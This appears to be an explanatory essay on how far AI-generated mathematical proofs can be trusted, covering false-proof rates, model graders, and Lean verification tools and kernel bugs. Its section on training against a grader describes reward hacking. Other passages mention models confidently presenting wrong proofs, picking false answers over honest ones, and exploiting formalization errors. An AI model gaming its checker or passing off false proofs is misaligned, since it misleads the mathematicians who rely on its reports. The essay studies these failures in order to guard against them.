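| Kimi K2.6 | 13.7% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 58.0% |

The models differ far more in the first column than in the second, so skill at research mathematics is a poor predictor of whether a model will "prove" a false statement. GPT-5.5's 28% failure rate on the newer test may be an improvement over GPT-5's 29% on the older one, because the newer statements are much harder.

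These figures limit what a model's bare announcement of a proof is worth. Suppose someone gives a conjecture even odds, and suppose, generously, that the model would always present a proof if the conjecture were true. With GPT-5.5's failure rate, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{announced proof}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\times 0.283} \approx 0.78.$$

With Claude Opus 4.6's rate, the answer is 0.51, so the announcement is almost useless until somebody reads the proof. Models released since may well do better.

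### Confidence and silence

A model could also attach a probability to each proof, which would be a useful label if the model were *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the proofs it rates 80% likely to be right are right. There is little evidence on this for proofs. Petrov and colleagues collected 16 answers to each problem from each of two Qwen models, with a numerical confidence for every answer, and kept either the most or the least confident one. If confidence had tracked correctness, this should have removed many of the false proofs, but the largest drop was 6.4 points, and it came from keeping the larger model's *least* confident answer. The experiment shows only that confidence was a poor way to rank answers to the same question, and both models are old by the standards of late 2026.

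Silence would be more useful than a poor estimate. In February 2026 the First Proof project posed ten unpublished research questions, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, describe the strongest public models as consistently wrong on them rather than silent. Scoring rules are one possible reason. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points and no answer earns 0. Answering is worthwhile on average only if the chance of being right exceeds

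$$\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

In an ordinary exam $c = 0$, so guessing never scores lower than leaving a blank. The threshold is 50% at $c = 1$ and 90% at $c = 9$.

First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores in its third round, in October, to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. This penalty can only help a system that can tell its correct proofs from its wrong ones. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Every submission from a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 contained major errors.

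Developers also have reasons to discourage models from leaving a problem unanswered. Scientific American reported in June that a basic model given an unsolved problem tends to call it too hard or invent a solution. Companies and academics therefore add other models that check its work and prompt it to keep trying. These checking models then determine when it stops.

### A second model as grader

Researchers now routinely use models to grade AI proofs. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test in theoretical computer science, sends each problem and its final proof to GPT-5.5 three separate times and accepts the proof if at least two verdicts are favourable.

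Researchers test whether such a grader can be trusted by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. The overall agreement rate can mislead. If 90% of the proofs in a collection are correct, a grader that accepts every proof will agree with the experts 90% of the time. Researchers therefore need both the share of correct proofs the grader accepts and the share of wrong proofs it rejects.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models grade proofs, using 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts with PhD-level training labelled each proof. They read every proof to the end because the first slip was often harmless and the fatal error came later. A grader could also reject a wrong proof for a bad reason, so another model compared the grader's explanation with the experts' notes.

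| Grader | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Wrong proofs rejected for a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than 60% of the wrong proofs. GPT-5.5 was stricter, but it rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them for reasons such as conventional omissions and harmless notation. It also missed kinds of error that it seldom makes itself. Structural faults, such as an incomplete argument, appeared in only 2 of its own 94 failed proofs but in 25 of the 112 wrong proofs it accepted. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which repeated automatic checks disagreed, so graders should do better on an ordinary sample.

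They did much better on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that a jury of three models came within a percentage point of the human-reviewed score for each of three competing models. One juror, GPT-5.4, came just as close on its own, but the other two scored some contestants too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions 66%, compared with a reviewed score of 47%. However, the human reviewers worked after the jury had graded, so some of the agreement may reflect deference to the jury.

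### When right proofs are rare

Even an accurate grader can leave a reader with mostly wrong proofs. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 300 are right, and a grader accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 285 right proofs and 70 wrong ones. That makes 355, of which about 80% are right. In general, if a fraction $r$ of the proofs are right, and the grader accepts a fraction $a$ of the right ones and $b$ of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted proofs that are right is

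$$\frac{ar}{ar + b(1-r)}.$$

| Grader | If 30% of proofs are right | If 10% are right | If 1% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary ($a$ = 95%, $b$ = 10%) | 80% | 51% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 ($a$ = 78.9%, $b$ = 26.7%) | 56% | 25% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 ($a$ = 96.4%, $b$ = 62.1%) | 40% | 15% | 2% |

The lower two rows use the rates from Kong and colleagues' difficult sample, so they are pessimistic. But the columns on the right are realistic for research. For example, OpenAI reported results on about 9% of the problems attempted in its October release.

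Combining graders helps if they make different mistakes. If a proof had to pass two independent graders like the imaginary one, 90% of right proofs would pass but only 1% of wrong ones. With 10% of the proofs right, the share of accepted proofs that are right would rise from 51% with one grader to 91% with two.

Running one grader several times helps much less. Kong and colleagues trained their own grader and accepted a proof only if eight separate passes all approved it. On 94 held-out proofs, this cut the share of wrong proofs accepted from 23% to 15%, while the share of right proofs accepted fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. If each pass had independently approved any right proof with probability 81.4% and any wrong one with probability 23%, all eight would have approved only $0.814^8$, or about 19%, of the right proofs and almost none of the wrong ones. The eight passes evidently made mostly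 the same mistakes, so "eight checks passed" is a misleading label if one model did all eight.

### Training against a grader

A grader's error rates describe the proofs in its test, and training can produce proofs of another kind. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many proofs, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Right proofs score well, but so do wrong ones that the grader misses. On a problem the model cannot solve, those are the only high-scoring proofs it can produce. If each wrong proof has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, at least one of 20 attempts will get through with probability

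$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

Training then reinforces whatever got that proof accepted, which may have been a correct idea in one part of the argument, a confident tone, or a citation that the grader could not look up. In the formula above, $b$ rises, while the published table still shows the accuracy measured before training. Terence Tao warns in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that AI systems "will cheat like crazy" to reach a goal they have been given.

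Petrov and colleagues saw a mild version of this without any training. They had a model pick the best of four of its own answers to each false statement. It often picked a false proof even when at least one of the other answers was honest.

There are partial remedies. Kong and colleagues rewarded their grader for explaining errors as the experts had, as well as for reaching the right verdict, and the share of wrong proofs it rejected rose from 67% to 72%. *TCSAlgBench* keeps its three final verdicts separate from the verifier that guides the search for a proof. This helps to the extent that the final graders and the verifier miss different errors.

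### How well do experts find the errors?

Writing style once gave human readers some help in spotting wrong proofs. Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible writer and would emphasize the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". Correct AI proofs can also be badly written. ProofCouncil solved nine of First Proof's ten October problems, yet a third of its answers got negative average scores for exposition. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a badly written proof could still get full credit for correctness.

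*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of experts refereeing AI proofs. In June, 30 specialists met at Harvard for two days to referee 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three specialists read each solution. When some asked how to distinguish minor revisions from major ones, the editors said an error was minor if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone needing to review the fix.

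The referees repeatedly found that the AI solutions explained routine steps in detail and glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments", and some cited papers that did not contain the result. An expert who knows this can go straight to the hard step and look up the citations. Those checks would not have helped much in finding the wrong sign in OpenAI's paper on abelian eightfolds, which was an error in a simple count.

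Such refereeing takes a lot of expert time. Thirty people for two days is about a day and a half per solution, and no solution could be longer than 12 pages. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would have needed about 1,100 expert-days, even if every one had been that short. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, had the same problem with far fewer proofs. They had one copy of GPT-5 write proofs and another check them, and reported settling almost a third of 66 conjectures in number theory. But they warned at the start of the paper that the remaining work, part of it done by humans, was taking much longer than expected, and that readers should not yet take any of the proofs as correct.

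First Proof was designed to measure the AI systems, not the referees. Measuring how often experts miss errors would require giving them proofs with known errors. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg review older research on how mathematicians read, which is suggestive but concerns proofs written by humans. Some studies indicate that mathematicians judge a proof by its overall idea and methods, while eye-tracking experiments suggest that they read line by line. Studies of journals indicate that referees often do not check correctness thoroughly.

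*Automation bias* is the tendency to scrutinize a machine's output less than it deserves. Nobody seems to have measured it directly among mathematicians. Le Duc and Liberti think that people who know formal systems trust anything labelled "formally certified" beyond all doubt, but this is only their impression. Tanswell and Berg think people are bad at staying alert for rare errors, but concede that the claim is too general to test directly. Researchers could easily test a narrower version. They could give groups of mathematicians the same flawed proof, tell one group that a colleague wrote it, another that a model wrote it and a third that it has passed an automatic check, and count how many in each group find the flaw.

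### Can a model's proof justify belief?

Tanswell and Berg argue that a proof from a language model can never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become.

Their first argument adapts a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A model trains on finitely many examples, which fit many different rules. It might have learned an operation that matches addition in every case anyone has checked, but makes $2+2$ equal 5 on line 1,389 of a proof. Humans also learn from finitely many examples, but they share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge like this. A model's past success is therefore only probabilistic evidence that its next proof is correct, just as passing the Miller–Rabin test is only probabilistic evidence that a number is prime.

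This is a good reason not to rely on a proof that nobody has read. It is a much weaker reason once somebody has read it, because the reader can see the false equation on line 1,389. Tanswell and Berg anticipate this reply, and their second argument is that such checking is "largely a mirage" for proofs of any considerable complexity. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for a person reduced to backing up a machine. They argue that errors in a model's proof can be anywhere and that fluent prose hides them. Readers also find it harder to stay alert as errors become rarer.

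Checking a proof can be difficult and still succeed. Alpöge found his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude, and anyone can confirm it by working through the algebra, just as they could if he had found it without AI. Long proofs are hard to check whether a person or a machine wrote them. Mathematicians accepted the classification of finite simple groups for decades while its papers contained dozens of undetected errors. The First Proof referees' experience suggests that errors in AI proofs are not randomly distributed.

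Greater reliability makes checking more tedious, but it doesn't have to leave readers worse off. Suppose 10% of proofs are wrong and readers catch 80% of those, leaving 2% of all proofs wrong and undetected. If only 1% of proofs are wrong and readers become careless and catch just 40% of those, the undetected share falls to 0.6%. Even if readers caught none, they would accept wrong proofs half as often as before, since the undetected share would be 1%.

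Duede and Davey defend a more hopeful view in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Knowledge is *a priori* if its justification does not depend on observation or experiment. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma this morning may use it without first testing their memory. The philosopher Tyler Burge calls memory a "rational resource", something we are entitled to trust unless we have a reason not to. Following Burge, Duede and Davey extend this entitlement to Appel and Haken's program for the four-colour theorem, because the program carried out Appel and Haken's own reasoning in steps they understood. Duede and Davey call such a program *mathematically transparent*.

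Duede and Davey argue that we can know a theorem a priori when an opaque model writes out a proof in a strict logical form and a transparent program checks every step, even if the proof is too long for any human to read. By contrast, a neural network that had never misjudged whether a map needs more than four colours would provide only inductive evidence, because nobody could say how it reached its verdicts.

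Both papers treat the output of an opaque program as inductive evidence when the only reason to trust the program is its good record. A model grader is such a program, so "three GPT-5.5 verdicts, two favourable" is inductive evidence. So is a probabilistic test's result that a number is prime, but model graders have no theorem like Rabin's to limit their error rate.

Duede and Davey's argument depends on the program being transparent *to us*. Appel and Haken understood their program, but most people who read that a proof has passed a checker have never studied the checker, so they are relying on others who have. That can be an excellent reason for belief, but it is less like relying on one's own memory. The entitlement also lapses if someone discovers a relevant fault in the program.

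Tanswell and Berg object that a language model often translates the prose proof into code, and that the result is only as trustworthy as the translation. They are right that if the checker rejects the code, the fault may lie in the translation rather than the proof. They add that if the checker accepts the code, the model may have made the theorem trivial or added an assumption, so a human still has to check the formal proof.

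This overstates the human's task. Once a person has confirmed that the formal statement, with its definitions and assumptions, expresses the intended theorem, any proof of it that a sound checker accepts establishes the theorem, whether or not it follows the prose. Le Duc and Liberti say of their own procedure that the prose proof may still be wrong even when the formal proof beside it is accepted. Checking only the formal statement can leave far less to read. OpenAI's 199-page manuscript on the zeta function, for example, has a nine-line formal statement.

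## What does "checked in Lean" establish?

A nine-line formal statement is quick to read, but reading it helps only if those nine lines are what Lean proved. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard explained on his blog, Xena, how to find out. He was replying to two opposite views of the Lean code in OpenAI's October release. Some people thought the papers with code had to be correct, because that is how Lean works. Others thought the code showed very little, because Lean had recently had a bug in its kernel and AI systems exploit whatever shortcuts they find. Buzzard thinks Lean code can tell a reader a good deal, provided somebody first asks four questions about it:

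1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

When he wrote, nobody had yet answered all four for many of OpenAI's papers, though he had no reason to expect bad answers.

### Statement match

In Lean, stating a theorem and proving it are separate steps. Buzzard gives a definition named `FermatsLastTheorem`, which in ordinary notation reads

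$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N} \text{ with } n \ge 3: \quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

The definition compiles, and a hurried reader would take it for Fermat's Last Theorem. But the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean gives no warning because it accepts any well-formed statement, true or false, and would reject only an attempted proof of this one.

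That makes this mistake fairly safe. Anyone who tries to prove the statement will fail and trace the failure back to the zero. Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous. Suppose the author had typed $n < 0$ instead of $n \ge 3$. No natural number is below 0, so the statement would be true with no cases to check, and a one-line proof would compile.

A repository can also contain a correct proof of a theorem other than the paper's main result. This is the case for about 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which dates from 1960. The conjecture is that the multiplicity of a ring, a number that measures how singular a point is, cannot fall when one passes to a larger ring in a well-behaved way. The headline theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls the corollary impressive in itself, but the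 proof of the full conjecture is still informal, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression is that some formalizations were unfinished on the day of the release and OpenAI published what it had. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on the social network Mathstodon, believed that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, about describing spaces by algebra, had the same defect.

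A mathematician who knows Lean can find the problem with zero in seconds. Other statements take far longer to check because they depend on long chains of definitions. Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), but research mathematics needs many more. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A year earlier, he had pointed out that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture could not be stated in Mathlib either. The conjecture is that two invariants of an elliptic curve are equal, and Mathlib defined neither.

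The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case, since Axiom Math has already announced a formal proof. The theorem lists all such groups, including 26 "sporadic" ones that fit no general pattern. Axiom's formal statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library, and its file imports more than 250,000 lines from that library. The crucial lines are the 5,600 or so that contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Independent experts told Quanta Magazine that they were satisfied with Axiom's formalizations, but that is a more general judgement than saying they had checked those definitions.

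Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A proof does rule out errors that make a statement too strong to be true, but not errors that make it too weak. If a slip in a definition had turned one sporadic group into something else, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. But if an error had only added an unnecessary entry, every finite simple group would still be on the list and the theorem would still be true.

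Small projects also have mismatches between what they claim and what they prove. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files behind a website whose pages a language model writes. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved. The audit listed 20 further discrepancies for later correction. In most of those, the file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page described the real thing that the definition stood for.

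### An Erdős problem that was easier than intended

Even a formal statement that matches the written problem may miss what the problem's author had in mind. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The problem begins with whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 7, for which

$$\frac{1}{3-1} + \frac{1}{4-1} + \frac{1}{7-1} = 1.$$

The general condition is that this sum is at least 1. Erdős asked whether every large enough number is then a sum of powers of 3, 4 and 7, with no power of the same base used twice.

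The difficulty depends on whether $3^0 = 4^0 = 7^0 = 1$ counts as a power. If it does, the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. By Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of entries from an increasing list that starts with 1 if each entry is at most 1 more than the sum of all earlier entries. For any entry $x$, the powers of $d$ below $x$ add up to at least $(x-1)/(d-1)$. The total over the three bases is at least $x - 1$, so the criterion holds, which solves the problem in a few lines. Without the 1s, the list begins with 3 and the criterion fails at the first entry.

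The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, and the easier one appears in two of his 1997 problem collections. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis and that nobody noticed the omission until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, tried Aristotle on the problem. Alexeev believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the conjecture on Thomas Bloom's website, and even slightly stronger.

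In the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Buzzard first responded that someone who knew the problem should confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom then confirmed that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one place, but said it did not appear to address the harder version. He speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997. The label "Aristotle solved problem 124" led people to think of the harder question. An accurate label would have been "Aristotle proved the 1997 version of problem 124".

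The mathematician John Baez notes that Aristotle found a trivial proof for problem 480 by exploiting an error in the problem's Lean formalization.

### Does the code compile?

A Lean file is only text until somebody compiles it. Lean reads the files in order, runs their tactics and passes the resulting proof objects to the kernel. If Lean stops with an error, there is no formal proof yet, however convincing the file looks.

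A short file compiles in seconds. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to more than 13 million lines, and the company asked Buzzard to examine it. He put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete all his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled there but took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib, as Buzzard reported in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026). The argument works only for prime exponents from 17 up, but other mathematicians had already formalized the proof for the smaller odd primes.

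Very few readers can repeat a check of that size, so most have to trust someone who has run it. That trust is better justified when several people have run the check on their own machines. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people reported within a day that the code for Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis compiled and that they had obtained the same raw proof file.

Whether a file compiles also depends on the version of Lean. Two of the 26 files in the Artificial Wasteland audit had stopped compiling under newer releases, one at version 4.33.0 and the other at 4.35.0. Their mathematics was unaffected, and the repairs changed none of the statements. But a reader who followed the published instructions for one of them with the current Lean got three errors. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions specified the required Lean release.

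### `sorry`, axioms and compiled computation

In February 2026, shortly before the First Proof organizers revealed their solutions, Tao warned that a "Lean certificate" written by an AI without supervision from a Lean expert could be "unsatisfactory or even worthless". He gave these ways it could happen:

- The proof may add axioms beyond Lean's standard three.
- It may rely on malicious metaprogramming, meaning code that manipulates Lean itself.
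- The formal statement may contain a subtle error that lets the proof succeed on a technicality. Tao thought this a particular risk when an AI had also written the statement.

Axioms are the easiest of these to check, because Lean can list them. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The three standard ones describe ordinary mathematical practice:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
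- `Classical.choice` picks an object of some kind once there is known to be one. Lean uses it to derive the rule that every statement is either true or false.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when one builds a new kind of object by grouping old ones. For example, 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.

Together with Lean's basic rules, these axioms are slightly stronger than ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) compares Lean with ZFC plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. It shows that the two systems prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, a language for talking about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. In principle, then, Lean can prove some arithmetical statements that ZFC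 cannot, such as the statement that ZFC contains no contradiction. Few number theorists would doubt a theorem about primes for this reason.

An author who has not finished a proof can write `sorry` in place of the missing part. Lean accepts `sorry` as a proof of any statement, with a warning, so work on the rest can continue. The editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. These marks rule out a `sorry` in the theorem's own proof, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that they still appear if the proof uses a lemma whose own proof contains one.

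The command `#print axioms` finds such gaps, because Lean treats each `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`. The command goes through everything a theorem depends on and prints one line. Here are four invented examples:

```
'finished' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
'draft' depends on axioms: [propext, sorryAx]
'schoenfeld' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, riemann_hypothesis]
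'million_cases' depends on axioms: [propext, million_cases._native.native_decide.ax_1_1]
```

Each line works as an automatic status label.

| What the line contains | Status of the theorem |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the three standard axioms | A complete formal proof |
| `sorryAx` | Unfinished, here or in something it depends on |
| An axiom that the author declared | A conditional theorem, only as good as that axiom |
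| A name containing `_native` | A formal proof that relies on the result of compiled code |

However, the label can omit a condition. Before November 2026, an author could have formalized Schoenfeld's bound by declaring the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, which would have produced the third line above. The author could also have proved the sentence "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then the bound holds". That sentence needs no extra axiom, so its axiom report would look like the first line. A reader looking for assumptions has to check both the axiom report and the formal statement.

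The last row of the table concerns exhaustive computations. Suppose a proof needs a computer to check a million cases. The kernel can do this by applying Lean's logical rules, but it is slow. A tactic called `native_decide` instead has Lean compile the check to machine code, run it, and accept the answer without verifying it in the kernel. This is much faster, but the theorem then also depends on Lean's compiler and on any library instruction that makes the compiler replace a slow function with a fast one. If the two functions differ on even one input, a user can prove something false. The Lean Language Reference considers certain tactics that use compiled code in a fixed way, such as `bv_decide`, generally trustworthy, but is more cautious about using compiled code in general.

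Until early 2026, every theorem of this kind carried the same label, `Lean.trustCompiler`. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced a change that gives each computation its own axiom, as in the last of the four lines above. Lean's report now shows how many compiled computations a proof relies on, and a user can click each name to see where it came from. Previously, the kernel called the compiler while checking the proof, so outside checkers, which have no access to the compiler, could not check such proofs.

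An axiom report can also change between Lean versions even when the file stays the same. In the Artificial Wasteland audit, a one-line theorem about even numbers depended on two of the three standard axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and on all three under 4.36.0, because Lean had found a different proof of a routine fact in its own library. Eight of the site's theorems came to depend on `Classical.choice` in this way, which made their published labels wrong, since their pages said they did not use it. The change was harmless to anyone who accepts the standard axioms.

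### Does the code prove the theorem as stated?

`#print axioms` runs inside the same program as the proof, so it is reliable only if the proof's author is honest. A Lean file can add new tactics, which can do anything a program can do. The file might also change the notation in a theorem, or define its own `RiemannHypothesis` to mean that 1 equals 1. Someone reading the theorem statement would then see a familiar name, and `#print axioms` would list no unexpected axioms.

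The Lean documentation calls a proof attempt *honest* if its author is trying to produce a valid proof, however many mistakes it contains, and *malicious* if the code goes out of its way to mislead. The Lean Language Reference puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. This is a precaution and does not imply that models usually cheat. It describes four levels of checking, each of which also catches everything above it in this table:

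| Check | What it newly catches |
|---|---|
| Blue double check marks | An unfinished proof of the theorem itself, and honest bugs in tactics |
| `#print axioms` | Gaps in anything the theorem depends on, and extra axioms |
| `lean4checker`, which passes the stored proofs through the kernel again | Code that added a theorem to Lean's records without a kernel check |
| `comparator`, with outside checkers | Malicious code, a changed statement, and bugs that only some of the checkers have |

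To use `comparator`, a person writes the intended statement in a separate file, the *challenge*, with `sorry` where the proof should go. The tool compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it then checks that the exported theorem has exactly the same statement as the challenge, and runs one or more kernels on the proof.

Leonardo de Moura's slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* include a small example. The challenge names a number `large` without giving its value, and states that 37 is less than `large`. The solution sets `large` to 38 and proves the inequality, but 39 would also have worked. Whoever writes a challenge should therefore leave blank only what the solver is free to choose.

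With `comparator`, a reader has to check only the statement in the challenge, not the millions of lines in the submission. But a person still has to get that statement right. If the challenge contained Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, `comparator` would correctly report that no submission proved it. If it contained the version with $n < 0$, a worthless one-line proof would pass. The documentation also lists some remaining assumptions: Lean's logic is sound, the sandbox is secure, and `comparator` works properly.

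Buzzard's fourth question concerns faults in the kernel. Answering it means running other kernels on the same proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean has included four additional kernels since version 4.35.0 and that the command `lake check --paranoid` runs them all.

### The four questions applied to the Riemann hypothesis

Nine days after Buzzard's post, the Lean and Mathlib communities used his four questions to certify Alpöge's proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of many of the checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

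| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | Yes. It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. All 175,187 files compiled without errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent tools confirmed the match, and the proof uses only the three standard axioms |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Several independently written kernels accepted the proof |

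The first answer was unusually easy to give because the definition of the hypothesis fits on one line, using the zeta function already in Mathlib, and people had examined it before there was a proof. The definitions of the sporadic groups in Axiom's theorem had not been examined beforehand. A 17-million-line proof can therefore deserve more trust than a shorter one whose statement depends on thousands of unread lines.

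Sutherland also made the later checks easier to repeat by publishing the exported proof, about 62 gigabytes, with digital fingerprints that show whether a copy is identical. Anyone with roughly 100 gigabytes of memory can check it without compiling the source. One of the kernels, `con-leche`, checked it in under four minutes on 64 processor threads.

Sutherland recorded several outcomes besides "pass". When he last updated the page on November 20, some checks were still running. Two kernels, in the versions that came with Lean 4.36.0, had "declined" the proof because they did not support one of its features. He noted that this was not a rejection, and a newer version of one of the kernels accepted the whole proof. A simple count of passes and failures would have omitted or misreported these checks.

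### Formalizing one's own papers

Mathematicians have begun to check their own work this way. Formalization used to be too slow for this. Hales estimated that his team spent about 20 work-years formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and the company announced in November that the same job now took 30 hours, as Quanta Magazine reported.

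In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Mitchell Taylor describes how this changed his research. He had little programming experience when he took a Lean course in Zürich in autumn 2025, and he thinks he was probably its worst student. In February 2026 Jaume de Dios Pont, the colleague who had taught the course, suggested that language models could now formalize research papers. Within a month they had formalized two of their joint papers in Lean. More than a dozen mathematicians in their circle have since done the same, and Taylor has published instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model.

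The model writes the proofs, and Taylor's job is to make sure that the definitions and statements say what he means. About ten hours of class time had taught him enough Lean to do this with confidence. He distinguishes between two ways of working:

- In *autoformalization*, a model writes the code with little human input. Taylor uses this to check quickly that a theorem is correct.
- In *semi-autoformalization*, a person guides the definitions and statements. Taylor uses this to explore the overall structure of a proof or a whole field.

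He still thinks that writing Mathlib-quality code by hand gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, because the author has to find the best way to state and prove it.

Taylor also formalizes parts of a paper before the rest exists. A typical paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations divides into five or six largely separate pieces that have to fit together at the end. He and his co-authors treat each formally proved piece as a "checkpoint", which lets them take bigger risks with the others. A draft written this way contains both formal and informal proofs, so "checked in Lean" is accurate for only some of its theorems so far.

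Ten hours of training was enough for Taylor because he was checking his own theorems and already knew what the statements should mean. A referee would have to work that out from the paper. Taylor's field also has a shared library, because his colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz put the core theory of Banach lattices, a topic in analysis, into Lean in about two months. Other authors can now state their theorems with the library's definitions, and a reader who has checked those definitions once doesn't need to check them again for each new paper.

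## Can a proof checker accept a false statement?

A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's official kernel turned out to have several in the summer of 2026, and one led it to accept a disproof of a famous conjecture.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds 1, and then repeats this with the result. Starting from 6, the procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, so a disproof has to show that some number never does.

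On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, written with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a copy of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Kumar knew the disproof was wrong. He had found a bug in Lean's kernel and was using it to publicize his company, which relies on Candle, a formally verified proof checker he helped write.

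On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it to Lean's developers. They posted a fix an hour later and released a patched version the same day. De Moura then published a postmortem, which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

`False` is Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. A system that can prove `False` can prove anything. For example, if someone has proved 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by any number $n$ gives $0 = n$, so all numbers are equal and every equation between numbers holds. The same thing happens outside arithmetic. Suppose someone has proved both a statement A and its negation. Then "A or B" follows from A, whatever B is, and since A is also false, B must be true. B could be the Collatz conjecture or its negation, so Kumar's proof contained no information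 about the Collatz procedure.

A soundness bug does not make a kernel's earlier theorems false, because most proofs never use the faulty code. Anyone worried about a particular proof can recheck it with the repaired kernel.

The fault was in how Lean's kernel handled *inductive types*. The definition of an inductive type lists the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. In a *nested* inductive type, the members sit inside some other structure, as in a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary type to handle this nesting. If the outer structure had a parameter that none of its fields mentioned, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression the user had supplied for it. An ill-formed expression could then lead to a proof of `False`.

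Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads source code does check the parameter. An exploit had to include a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

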